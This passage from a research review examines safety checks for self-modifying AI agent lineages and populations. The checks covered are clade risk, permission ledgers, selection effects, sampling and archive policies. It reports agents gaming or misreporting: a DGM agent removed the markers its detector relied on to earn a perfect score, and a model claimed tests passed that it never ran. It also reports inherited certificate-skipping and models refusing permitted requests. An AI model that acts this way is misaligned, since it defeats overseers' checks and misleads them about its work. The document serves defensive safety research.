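A developer who had run only the first lineage would have concluded that SkillOpt made attacks less successful and barely affected unauthorised changes. Repeating the whole process shows how reliably a method produces an effect, which further tests of one endpoint cannot show. But three lineages are very few. If learning had no effect on a measure, the measure would still rise in all three about one time in eight by chance. Li and Zhu claim no statistical significance. They treat the 15 task families as their units of analysis, because the hundreds of episodes are repeated measurements of those families. Each lineage also contained only one round of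 learning, so the audit did not measure losses that build up over many generations.

A harmless repair can expose a danger that an agent's incompetence had hidden. Agent Workflow Memory at first appeared to be the safest method, with only 19.5 per cent of attacks succeeding, but its agent solved just 31.9 per cent of ordinary tasks. The stored procedures used a text format that the agent's software could not execute, and in 380 of 540 runs the agent used no tools at all. When Li and Zhu removed only the formatting tags, the agent solved 75.6 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 57.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, more than against the starting agent. They added this test after seeing the first results.

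### A perfect score from a disabled detector

One DGM experiment illustrates how a record of changes can show what a score does not. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. It could therefore report that tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could solve this problem.

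Each version attempted three coding tasks. On each task, it could score one point for not inventing any tool use and another for using real tools throughout. To detect invented tool use, the harness marked every real tool call in the log. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents could not see the detector's code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it.

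One agent reached a perfect average of 2.0 after two modifications. Another reached 1.67 more gradually. Its ancestors first improved the logging so that invented tool use was easier to detect, then tried ways of dealing with it, such as deleting invented results from the output.

The first agent scored higher, but the change record showed that its last modification had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could no longer recognise an imitation, and the model could still invent tool use.

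The edit was easy to mistake for routine tidying. It replaced the markers with a more structured log format, and a comment in the code described it that way. A reviewer would have needed to know that the detector relied on the markers.

A single modification did the damage, so reviewing that step would have been enough to catch it. If nobody catches it at the time, comparing any descendants with the founder becomes more useful, because they would probably have inherited the new log format from their parents.

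### Tracing a behaviour to its source

When a test finds a harmful behaviour in an endpoint, the developer needs to know which change introduced it, because other versions may have inherited the same change. Gong and colleagues warn that a newly discovered failure may be older than the test that found it. To find out when the failure first appeared, the developer has to run the new test on saved ancestors.

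A developer can find the step that introduced a behaviour without testing every version in the lineage. Suppose a lineage has 64 steps, the founder does not have the behaviour, and the behaviour never disappears once it has entered. The developer can test the version in the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeat until one step remains. Testing six versions is enough. If the behaviour occurs in 10 per cent of runs, running a version 44 times leaves about a 1 per cent chance of missing it. The search then takes at most 264 runs, compared with 2,816 if every version after the founder is run 44 times.

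The search can point to the wrong step if the behaviour comes and goes, or if the agent was too incompetent to show it until a later repair. The developer can test a suspected cause by removing that change from the endpoint agent and rerunning it, as Lenski and colleagues did with digital organisms.

A family tree shows only how a fault could have spread. Two versions may share a fault because they inherited it, or because the same model made the same mistake twice. Deleting a fault's source may not remove the fault. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which malicious records had shaped an agent's skills, and 80 per cent of the attacks that worked through those skills persisted after the researchers deleted the records.

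### Estimating the risk among future descendants

A version can be safe and still be a dangerous starting point for further changes. Clade-metaproductivity, the measure behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, forecasts the best performance among a version's future descendants, and a similar formula can describe risk. What follows is derived from that measure, and no one has tested it on agents.

Let $h(a')$ be 1 if version $a'$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The clade risk of version $a$ is then

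$$R_\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(T_B,a)} h(a')\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the search policy and $C(T_B,a)$ is the clade of $a$ when the budget runs out. The maximum is 1 if any member of the clade is unsafe, so $R_\pi(a)$ is the probability that the search produces at least one unsafe version in that clade.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates performance by pooling test results over the clade, but a pooled average is a poor guide to risk. Suppose a clade has 20 versions and each completes 50 safety tests. One version commits 20 violations and the others commit none, so the pooled violation rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2 per cent. A clade in which every version commits one violation has the same pooled rate. If the limit is 5 per cent per version, the first clade contains a clearly unsafe version, with a rate of 40 per cent, while the second may contain no unsafe versions.

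Clade risk also depends on how often the search picks parents from the clade and how long the search runs. Suppose each edit to a member of the clade has a 1 per cent chance of producing an unsafe version, and the search has 80 parent draws left. If 5 per cent of those parents come from the clade, the chance of at least one unsafe descendant is about 4 per cent. If half of them do, the chance is 33 per cent, and it rises to 55 per cent with 160 draws. An estimate of clade risk therefore means little unless it states the policy for selecting parents and the budget of draws.

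The shape of the family tree also matters. Suppose any one safeguard is enough to keep an agent safe, each edit has a 2 per cent chance of removing one safeguard, and the search makes 20 more edits.

| Safeguards in the starting version | Risk if all 20 edits start from that version | Risk if each edit starts from the previous child |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 33% |
| Two | 0% | 6% |

Safeguard losses can accumulate when each edit builds on the last, whereas no child can lose more than one safeguard when every edit starts from the same version. A starting version with one safeguard could pass the same safety test as a version with more than one, but it has a much higher clade risk.

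Selection can raise the risk further if unsafe versions score well. Gong and colleagues propose measuring this as the average risk of the candidates the search selects minus the average risk of all the candidates it chose from. If two equally likely candidates cause harm in 10 and 30 per cent of cases and the search always picks the second, the difference is 10 percentage points. To calculate this, the developer must also keep and test the rejected candidates.

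A clean record is limited evidence that a lineage is safe, as it is for test runs. After 40 safe descendants, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be about 7 per cent, and at that rate another 40 would almost certainly include an unsafe one. The descendants also share much of their code, so they provide even less evidence than this calculation implies, because it treats them as independent. Untested descendants provide no evidence, so they don't count towards the observed rate. If a developer has tested ten of a clade's 30 versions and found one unsafe, the observed rate is one in ten, not one in 30.

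High clade risk is a reason to be cautious about using a version as a parent, but the version itself may still be safe to deploy if nobody edits it further.

### If only the endpoint runs, does its history matter?

The main objection to checking a lineage is that users only interact with the final agent. Two agents with the same code, memory and model will behave alike, whatever their ancestors did. A complete test of the final agent would therefore show whether it is safe, without any check of its history.

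This is correct for a complete test, but real tests miss things. Suppose a test passes every safe agent and one in five unsafe ones. Before the test, a developer thinks an agent has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe if its history is unremarkable, and a 30 per cent chance if an ancestor removed some of the monitoring. After a pass, the chance is about 1 per cent for the first agent and 8 per cent for the second. Both figures would be zero if the test caught every unsafe agent, and an agent's history matters more as the test misses more of them.

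A developer can also use a lineage's history to decide which interactions to check first. A lineage with 20 changes contains 190 pairs of changes that might interact. If three of the changes affected safeguards, the developer could start with the 54 pairs that include at least one of those three. In the DGM's detector case, anyone who knew that the logging had changed could have used a detector that did not depend on the log.

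Parents and children run during the search, so the premise that only the endpoint runs is false then too. One of the DGM's SWE-bench searches took about two weeks.

Duan and colleagues' experiments with simple programs show how much an endpoint test can miss about this period. Under the existing gate, about 141 of the 464 runs fell below their starting program's safety-related score at some point, but only 36 were still below it at the end. In the other 105, a worse version had been in use along the way, but the final version scored no lower than the starting program. How much that matters depends on what the sandbox allows a bad version to do.

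In the same figures, a rule that rejected every endpoint with a degraded ancestor would have rejected all 141, including the 105 that had recovered. Real agents may recover less completely than these small programs, because a harness can retain a memory or a tool from its unsafe period. Even so, a degraded ancestor is a better reason to test an endpoint further than to reject it automatically.

Checking a lineage also takes time and storage. Running 60 safety tests on every version in a lineage with 20 changes takes 1,260 runs, while testing only the founder and the endpoint takes 120. The developer also has to save each version's memory and tools along with its code, and still have access to the model it ran on. These checks find fewer problems when the developer uses a better gate, such as DoppelVet.

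## What must be checked across the whole population?

A lineage check follows one line of descent, so it cannot show what happens when versions from several lines run at the same time. For example, two agents can each stay within a spending limit but exceed it together. A population can also become more dangerous on average without any member changing, if the more dangerous members come to make up a larger share of it.

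### Shared budgets and permissions

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may submit payments, spend up to 100 units and run one process at a time. It produces two children with harmless changes. A gate that compares each child with its parent approves both, and each inherits the parent's permissions. Together, the children can now spend 200 units and run two processes at once. If every version splits this way, three rounds will produce eight versions that can spend 800 units in total.

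Permissions can also combine. Suppose one child keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send messages outside the company. If they cooperate, they can leak the data, even if nobody authorised an agent to do that. Testing either child alone will not reveal the problem, because each stays within its own permissions.

Zhu and Wang propose dividing a parent's authority among its children instead of copying it to each one. A ledger that the agents cannot edit records what each version may do and how much of its authority it has used. When a parent splits, it loses its authority, and its children receive shares that total no more than it had left. If the parent has used 25 of its 100 units, the children share at most 75. A separate program, the broker, checks every protected action against the ledger before the action takes effect. Candidates still in testing have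 no authority, so a search can produce any number of them without raising the total.

Each version's record also lists all its ancestors. When an operator revokes an ancestor, the broker refuses new protected actions from every descendant, including any that were offline at the time. A descendant can return to use only with a new grant from an independent authority. In an ordinary replacement, by contrast, the parent loses its authority but the child keeps the authority it received.

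*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows why revocation needs to cover a version's descendants. They gave hyperagents tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the meta agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Withdrawing only the version that first had the instruction would have left these descendants in use.

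Revocation also stops descendants that no longer have the fault. It can miss versions that do have it, because Zhu and Wang's ledger follows a single chain of parents. The Mendel Gödel Machine lets an agent adapt an idea from another lineage, which suggests that a faulty idea could survive in a branch that the revocation does not reach.

Rolling back to an earlier version does not restore authority the lineage has already used. The ledger treats the restored code as a new version, which can receive only what its predecessor had left. If a lineage has used 90 of its 100 units, restoring the founder's code leaves it with 10.

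Dividing a budget in advance can make some of it unusable. If ten children share 75 units equally, none of them can make a payment of 10. A single counter for all versions would avoid this, but one faulty version could then spend the whole budget.

### What Zhu and Wang proved and tested

Zhu and Wang prove that the combined authority of all active versions never exceeds the original grant or a separate ceiling for the population. They also prove that a parent and child never hold the same authority at the same time, and that no candidate can approve itself. The proofs rest on ten assumptions, including that every protected action passes through the broker, that the ledger records every descendant, and that the description of each action includes everything relevant to the rules. The proofs do not cover an agent that bypasses the broker, and they do not show that an agent will use its authority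 well.

Zhu and Wang ran a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It decided all 32 correctly through each of two command systems. A simulated rule that checked each new version separately against a fixed ceiling decided 29 correctly, and one of its three errors was letting siblings copy their parent's authority. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, so the results show that the prototype follows its design, but not how often real agents would exceed a shared limit.

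In one test, Zhu and Wang used the DGM's own editing tool to make a single change to a copy of the DGM's code. They had written the change in advance, so no model chose it. The original program (the parent) and the edited copy (the child) both passed all ten tests of the editing tool. The child then started in a new process and took over the parent's authority, and the broker refused the parent's next request. Zhu and Wang did not run the DGM's evolutionary loop, so the test covers one replacement, not a search with many active branches.

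### How average risk can rise when no agent changes

Suppose a population contains two variants, one that breaks a rule in 1 per cent of runs and one that breaks it in 6 per cent. A gate accepts any version with a rule-breaking rate below 10 per cent, so both pass. The operator also wants the population's average to stay below 3 per cent. At first, 90 per cent of the agents are the safer variant, and the average is 1.5 per cent. But the riskier variant leaves 1.5 times as many descendants, perhaps because it skips a confirmation step and so finishes more tasks.

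The *Price equation*, a standard tool in evolutionary biology, separates two causes of change in an average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here the trait $z$ is an agent's violation rate. An agent's relative fitness, $w$, is its number of descendants divided by the population's average, and $\Delta z$ is its descendants' violation rate minus its own. The covariance measures *selection*, the change that occurs because some agents leave more descendants than others. The remaining term measures *transmission*, the change that occurs because descendants differ from their parents.

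In the example, children are exactly like their parents, so $\Delta z$ is zero and the transmission term vanishes. A gate that compares each child with its parent measures only $\Delta z$, and therefore finds nothing wrong. The whole change comes from selection. If the safer variant leaves one descendant and the riskier one leaves 1.5, the average is 1.05, and their relative fitnesses are about 0.95 and 1.43. The covariance in the first generation is then

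$$0.9\times0.1\times(1.43-0.95)\times(6-1)\approx0.21$$

percentage points, which raises the average from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent. The next table continues the calculation.

| Generation | Share of the riskier variant | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 36% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 46% | 3.3% |

The population passes the 3 per cent limit in the fifth generation, although neither variant has changed. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, derives a formula for the crossing time. If $f_0$ is the riskier variant's initial share, $f_*$ is the share at which the average reaches the limit, and $r$ is the variant's relative reproduction rate, then

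$$t_*=\frac{1}{\ln r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{f_*(1-f_0)}{f_0(1-f_*)}\right)$$

With $f_0=0.1$, $f_*=0.4$ and $r=1.5$, this gives 4.4 generations, so the fifth is the first to exceed the limit.

The result depends on what the operator averages over. If the riskier agents also act 1.5 times as often, the average per action passes 3 per cent one generation earlier. An operator who cares about total harm should therefore weight each version by how much it is used.

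Cadotte also calculates how selection affects the expected number of violations. In that example, one variant breaks a rule 1 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. The riskier variant starts at 10 per cent of the population, which has 80 opportunities to break the rule over eight generations. The expected number of violations is 4.8 without selection and 22.3 if the riskier variant reproduces twice as fast.

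These forecasts ignore chance, which matters in small populations. In a population of two agents, one of each variant, a riskier variant with twice the fitness disappears 20 per cent of the time. Cadotte proves that when the riskier variant is at least as fit as the other, ignoring chance can overstate the expected number of violations but never understate it. The proof assumes that variants never mutate and that their relative fitness stays constant.

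### Does this happen in an archive?

The calculation also assumes that each generation replaces the last. This could describe a fixed number of running agents that the operator repeatedly updates to new versions. An archive that keeps every version changes more slowly. If each draw gives the riskier variant 1.5 times the weight of the safer one, the archive has to grow about 54-fold before its average passes 3 per cent. The average among new children passes 3 per cent sooner, after roughly 21-fold growth, so an operator should track them separately.

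A weight ratio of 1.5 is not extreme. Under the DGM's selection formula, a version that scores 46 per cent has about 1.5 times the weight of one that scores 40 per cent, if both have the same number of children.

Current growth can also be a poor guide to which variant will become common. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. In this model, the lines whose descendants sustain the highest average growth dominate in the long run, even if their early members do badly. Suppose one line grows by 20 per cent in every generation, while another shrinks by 20 per cent in each of its first two generations and then doubles in each later one. If they start at the same size, the second line is larger by the fourth generation.

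Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective performance on a well-defined task instead of human judgement. This removes one incentive to deceive, but automatic scores have weaknesses too. The DGM agent that deleted its log markers got a perfect score from an automatic scoring program.

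Researchers disagree about how much is already clear. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that competition within a population rewards agents for dropping safety checks, and that evaluating agents in isolation cannot detect this. The second claim is too strong for the example above, since an operator who measured both variants accurately could calculate the average from their shares. Isolated tests don't measure those shares or how they are changing. Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether selecting for usefulness erodes safety when all the proposed changes are harmless. They recommend studying this with a stream of harmless candidates, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of what the search selected and rejected.

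An operator could avoid the problem by requiring every version to stay below 3 per cent, because an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. But showing that a version meets this limit at 95 per cent confidence takes 99 clean test runs, and the rule would exclude the riskier variant. Checking the average is useful mainly when the operator is willing to keep some versions above the population's limit.

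### Lineages that are harmless alone

An agent's reproduction rate can depend on which other agents are present. Cadotte models two lineages that help each other reproduce. When either lineage is alone, each of its agents leaves 0.75 successors on average, so the lineage dies out. In simulations that started with 256 agents in an isolated lineage, an average of about eight remained after 12 generations, and the lineage did not grow in any of 32 runs.

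Together, the two lineages must start above a threshold size to grow. If both start slightly below it, at 0.49 in the model's units, their combined size falls from 0.98 to 0.19 over 30 generations. If both start at 0.51, their combined size rises from 1.02 to 7.7. Testing each lineage alone gives the same result for either starting size. A similar dependence could arise between lineages of agents if one builds tools that another needs to succeed.

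A population of unauthorised copies can also persist even when each line of copies is dying out. Suppose a monitor removes unauthorised copies so quickly that each leaves an average of 0.5 successors, but authorised agents accidentally create ten new ones per generation. The number of unauthorised copies settles at about 20. Cadotte shows that if the authorised population keeps growing, their number eventually grows at the same rate. A test of how fast each line dies out would miss this, so the operator also has to count new arrivals. This model applies to agents that can launch copies themselves, unlike DGM agents, which produce children only when the outer program triggers this.

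Behaviour can also spread without reproduction. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that imitate strategies they have seen succeed for others. It draws on game theory in which a harmful strategy dies out if few agents use it but takes over once enough do. An agent that behaves safely among safe agents may therefore behave differently in another group without any change to its code, so a gate that examines code changes would have nothing to check.

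### Finding a rare lineage

Stochastic tunnelling happens in a small minority of the population, so population averages hardly change until the new type spreads. For example, if 2 of the 100 versions in an archive break a rule in 40 per cent of runs and the other 98 break it in 1 per cent, the average rate across the archive is only 1.8 per cent.

Random samples can miss such a type as well. If the type makes up a share $x$ of a large population, a random sample of $n$ versions misses it with probability $(1-x)^n$. A sample of 20 therefore has about a 67 per cent chance ($0.98^{20}$) of missing a type that makes up 2 per cent of the population.

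| Share of versions with the new type | Chance that a sample of 20 misses it | Sample needed to include it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96% | about 1,500 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |

A small archive improves the odds only slightly. If 2 of 100 versions are of the dangerous type, a sample of 20 different versions misses both 64 per cent of the time, and the operator must test 78 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The operator may also test a dangerous version without recognising it. Suppose the type breaks a rule in 10 per cent of runs, and the operator runs each sampled version ten times. If 2 per cent of a large population is of that type, the operator has about a 23 per cent chance of seeing even one violation by it in a sample of 20.

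Biologists face the same difficulty with microbes. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, sequencing a whole population reliably tracks only mutations present in more than 5 to 10 per cent of it. Researchers can follow up to 500,000 lineages by giving each a genetic barcode, but the barcodes do not identify the mutation that makes a lineage grow. An archive has an advantage because it records every version's parent and code changes.

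A population-wide measure, such as population size, may not reveal a new ability until well after it first evolves. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli*, which normally cannot grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. A variant with a weak ability to do so evolved at around 31,000 generations, but the population grew several-fold only after stronger variants had evolved, by generation 33,000.

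An operator can use the family tree to choose a better sample, which helps most when the dangerous versions form a small, separate branch. Suppose an archive of 100 versions has ten branches and contains two dangerous versions, and the operator tests two versions from each branch. If the dangerous versions form a branch of their own, the sample always includes them. But if they belong to a branch of 30, the sample misses both about 87 per cent of the time, which is worse than a random sample of 20.

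Sampling by novelty can help find dangerous versions inside a large branch. The operator tests the versions whose code or behaviour differs most from those already tested. The size of a code change is an unreliable measure of this difference, since deleting a single line can remove a safeguard. Edits to permissions, logging or confirmation deserve priority even when short. A fixed set of tests can also reveal versions that behave unusually despite having similar code.

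Samples chosen in these ways are good for finding problems but give a distorted estimate of average risk. An operator who also needs to estimate average risk can add a random sample or weight each branch's results by its size.

Repeated sampling will usually find a type that is spreading, but only after it has become more common. If a type starts at 2 per cent and reproduces 1.5 times as fast as the rest, it reaches 13 per cent after five generations, and a sample of 20 then has only a 6 per cent chance of missing it. This delay may be acceptable for a minor fault, but not for one that could do serious damage in a single run. If the archive deletes nothing, the operator also cannot count on a rare type dying out, as most do in nature.

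### When population checks add nothing

Suppose an operator deploys one version and keeps all the others in a sandbox, where they have no outside permissions and share no memory with the deployed agent. Suppose also that the deployed agent cannot launch copies of itself. Users then face only the deployed version's risk, whatever the archive's average. A rare dangerous version in the archive matters only if somebody later deploys it or uses it as a parent. Money spent on sampling the archive would help users more if it were spent on testing the deployed version.

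Population checks are unnecessary for a property that every version has regardless of what the others do. If a proof shows that each agent always asks before deleting a file, adding more such agents cannot make any of them delete one without asking. A shared spending limit does need a population check because every agent's spending counts towards the same total. Even if only one version is deployed, the operator has to confirm that no older copy is still running with permission to make payments.

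## Should a version that fails a safety check stay in the archive?

When a check finds an unsafe version in an archive, the operator has three main options: delete it, make it less likely to be chosen as a parent, or keep it eligible as a parent in the sandbox but bar it from deployment.

| Policy | Can the failed version be a parent? | Can it go into use? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | No | No | Blocks every route that passes through it |
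| Penalise | Yes, but less often | Yes, if its score outweighs the penalty | Nobody knows how large the penalty should be |
| Contain | Yes | No | It may run again in the sandbox and pass its fault to its children |

The choice depends on how often good versions descend from unsafe ones, and on what an unsafe parent can do inside the sandbox.

### What deletion costs the search

Suppose an improvement needs $L$ separate changes. The search can make them in $L!$ different orders, and each order passes through $L-1$ intermediate versions. If each intermediate is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of orders in which every intermediate is safe is

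$$L!\,p^{L-1}$$

Four changes can be made in 24 orders. If 80 per cent of the intermediate versions are safe, about 12 orders are safe throughout, so deleting unsafe versions does little harm. If only 20 per cent are safe, the expected number of safe orders is about 0.2, so deleting unsafe versions will usually block every order.

The chance that a safe order exists differs from the expected number of safe orders. Different orders share intermediates, so safe orders tend to occur together. With four changes, the chance of at least one is about 99.6 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second.

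Biologists study a similar question about mutations. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (Krug, 2019) reviews work on paths along which every mutation raises fitness. In one experiment, five mutations in a bacterial gene together raised resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. Only 18 of the 120 orders in which the mutations could occur raised resistance at every step.

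The simplest models in this field assign each genotype an independent random fitness. In one of them, the average number of accessible paths is exactly 1, however long the paths are. Yet in simulations, most landscapes had no accessible path and a few had very many.

A gate that requires each version to score higher than its parent, as well as be safe, is much stricter. Suppose the three intermediate versions score between the founder and the endpoint, in random order. Only one order in six then raises the score at every step, so about two of the 12 safe orders in the first case would pass.

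Independence is a poor assumption for a harness, because whether one change is safe often depends on another. Suppose one of the four changes adds a tool for deleting files, and another adds a confirmation step that makes the tool safe. Only the orders that add the confirmation step before the tool are safe, and these make up 12 of the 24. The formula would predict about 9 safe orders, because 10 of the 14 possible intermediates are safe.

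The formula can also overestimate the number of safe orders. Suppose two of the four changes are each unsafe without the other, like the new log format and the monitor that reads it. Six of the 14 intermediates are safe, so the formula predicts about two safe orders, but there are none. A search that deletes unsafe versions can then succeed only if it makes both changes in one edit or finds a safe route that involves other changes.

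Detours can open more paths. In the antibiotic example, the number of accessible paths rose from 18 to 27 when researchers allowed mutations to reverse. Krug also recounts the biologist John Maynard Smith's argument that if each protein has $n$ neighbours one mutation away and a fraction $p$ of proteins work, a large connected network of working proteins is likely when $pn$ exceeds 1. If the same reasoning applies to harnesses, one with hundreds of possible edits could have a large network of safe versions even if most edits are unsafe, though the best endpoint might still lie outside that network.

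### How constrained search treats rule-breaking solutions

Evolutionary algorithms often have to find the best solution that satisfies fixed constraints, such as a weight limit. Researchers call a solution *feasible* if it satisfies them and *infeasible* if it does not. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, describe the most common treatment, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of an infeasible solution:

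$$W(x)=Z(x)-P(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the solution's score and $P(x)$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the violation.

Suppose one agent solves 60 per cent of its tasks and breaks a rule in 10 per cent of runs, while another solves 50 per cent and never breaks the rule. A penalty of one point for each percentage point of violations gives them equal scores, so any smaller penalty favours the unsafe agent. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that no principle determines the right size for the penalty. A very high penalty effectively deletes infeasible solutions, and a very low one lets those that score well fill the population.

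Their algorithm, FI-2Pop, avoids penalties by keeping two populations:

1. It tests every solution against the constraints and places it in the feasible or the infeasible population.
2. Among feasible solutions, it chooses parents by score alone.
3. Among infeasible solutions, it chooses the parents that violate the constraints least and ignores their scores.
4. It tests each child and places it in the population where it belongs, whichever population its parents came from.

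Selection therefore pushes the infeasible population towards the boundary of the feasible region, which is often where the best solution lies.

Kimbrough and colleagues examined one typical run in detail on a standard test problem with seven variables. The algorithm came within about 0.5 per cent of the best known value by generation 136 and nearly matched it by generation 5,000. The infeasible population produced about three feasible children each generation.

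In earlier tests, FI-2Pop beat standard ways of handling constraints and regularly outperformed GENOCOP, a strong rival program, with similar computing effort. In one of those tests, the first feasible solution appeared only after more than 2,500 generations. A search that deleted every infeasible solution would have had no parents until then.

Kimbrough and colleagues also explain when their method could do worse. If the best solution is far from the boundary, the infeasible population may only slow the search. If good solutions also lie near the boundary, the algorithm may settle for one of those, and deletion might then work better. They did not measure either effect, and the detailed run had no comparison with deletion. They state that nobody knows whether FI-2Pop beats random search on average across all problems with a given set of constraints.

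*Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* adapts the two populations to search for variety instead of high scores, which is closer to an archive's purpose. It applies them to game level design, where finding a large and varied set of feasible levels is hard.

FI-2Pop's rule for choosing infeasible parents could also suit an archive of agents. It would favour the failed versions closest to passing the safety test, whereas the DGM's selection formula favours those with the highest coding scores. The test would have to distinguish safe agents from incompetent ones, or the rule would favour agents too weak to do harm.

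### When the rules change after a version has passed

A version can also become unsafe without changing, because its situation changes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who did not create the DGM, studied what happens after such a change. They used small programs that carry out requests requiring permission. A separate language model, which stayed the same throughout, repeatedly rewrote the programs so that they would need fewer resources to run.

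A full permission check took 12 units, while looking up a permission token's version number took one. The model therefore often wrote programs that stored an earlier permission and reused it until the version number changed, and these programs passed every test.

The researchers then introduced a new kind of permission. In one task, it depended on a grant higher up a chain. Withdrawing that grant did not change the token's version number, so programs that relied on the number kept acting without permission. The founder remained correct because it ran a full check every time.

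In one experiment, the researchers followed 48 histories. Half used the archive of OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary coding program, and half used the DGM's own code for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. The new kind of permission appeared after eight edits. The table compares ways of selecting a program from the archive.

| Selection method | Edits | Unsafe on the original tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
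|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | 60 | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Scores refreshed after edit 20 | 60 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Stored scores | 100 | 22 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Current tests at each selection | 100 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

All 22 affected archives already held a correct program. In one of them, the selected program came from iteration 3 and had a stored score of 0.108, although it scored zero under the new tests. Correct programs from iterations 9 and 13 were available, but the system was still selecting the old one at iteration 100. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from iteration 13 before the model wrote any new code.

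The independent tests combined events in ways that had not occurred during the search. One program that failed them stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking one request updated that number, which made an outdated decision about another request look current. Refreshing a version's score can miss a fault like this if the tests don't include the combination of events that exposes it.

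All 22 unsafe programs came from histories in which GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed by refusing permitted requests. In a further 24 histories with Casbin, a real program for enforcing permissions, selection by stored scores chose 12 unsafe programs. Sonnet had edited some of these, so the problem was not specific to GPT. Selection by current tests chose no unsafe programs.

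*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists outdated archive scores among the warning signs that an agent's evaluation or memory has gone wrong. An operator who keeps old versions therefore needs to record which rules and tests produced each score.

### Rechecking parents or deployed versions

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested the two permissions separately, varying whether a program had to pass the current tests before it could be a parent and whether it had to pass them before it could go into use. The experiment had 72 histories, with 12 starting conditions for each combination of three editing models and two tasks. The permission rules changed after generation 4, and the search continued to generation 10.

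| Current tests required for | Unsafe at the end, original tests | Unsafe at the end, independent tests | Unsafe parents (of 432) | Unsafe programs in use (of 432) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 | 47 | 132 |
| Parents only | 22 | 23 | 0 | 132 |
| Programs in use only | 0 | 2 | 46 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns count each of the 72 histories once for every generation after the change, using the original tests.

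Testing only the parents did nothing to stop unsafe programs from running, because the system still chose which program to run based on old results. In 123 of the 132 cases where an unsafe program was in use, the system did not select a newly written program that had passed the current tests. Testing only the programs in use solved this problem, even though 46 of the parents were unsafe.

This is the best direct evidence for keeping unsafe versions as parents while barring them from use. It is unclear whether checking the parents as well helped, since a difference of two programs could easily be chance. Current tests on deployed programs required 23 per cent more tests per history, and the selected programs still cost 36 per cent less to run than the founder.

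### When every candidate fails

Rejecting unsafe children does not help if the version already in use is unsafe. Many systems keep the current version whenever no replacement passes. Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on 42 programs that had already failed. They asked GPT and Sonnet for two replacements for each program. Both replacements failed in six of GPT's cases and eight of Sonnet's. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, whereas returning to the founder restored safety in all 14.

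The researchers also followed 198 histories that started from correct programs. After full testing began in generation 4, the rule left unsafe programs in use 346 times, and each time, the system reran code that had just failed. All but one of these cases involved the model Qwen3 Coder, and they came from only nine starting programs, so the count is weak evidence of how often other systems would get stuck.

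An archive lets the operator return to older versions, but a version that once passed may no longer be safe. Zhang and colleagues looked up the last program to pass all the old tests in each of the 72 histories. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. The operator has to retest a fallback before using it, and stop the agent if nothing passes.

In a final variation, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program fail, including the founder. All 24 histories recovered within two generations. Deleting every failed version would have emptied these archives and left the model nothing to repair. Pausing until a repair passed avoided the one unsafe generation that occurred under the rule of keeping the current program.

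### Repairing the failed version or starting from the founder

A failed version may be a poor place to start the repair, even if the operator keeps it. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the same 42 failed programs under two conditions, each with six generations and the same tests and feedback. In one condition the model edited the current program, and in the other it edited the founder.

| Editing model | Still unsafe after editing the current program | Still unsafe after editing the founder |
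|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, each on its own failures | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Starting from the founder helped the weaker models considerably, and Qwen accounted for most of the difference. The stronger models could usually repair the failed program, so the starting point hardly mattered for them. When the weaker models received less detailed feedback, the figures rose to 20 and 4.

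Returning to the founder loses the improvements made since. An archive also makes it possible to return to the most recent ancestor that passes the current tests, which could keep some of those improvements, but the experiment did not test this.

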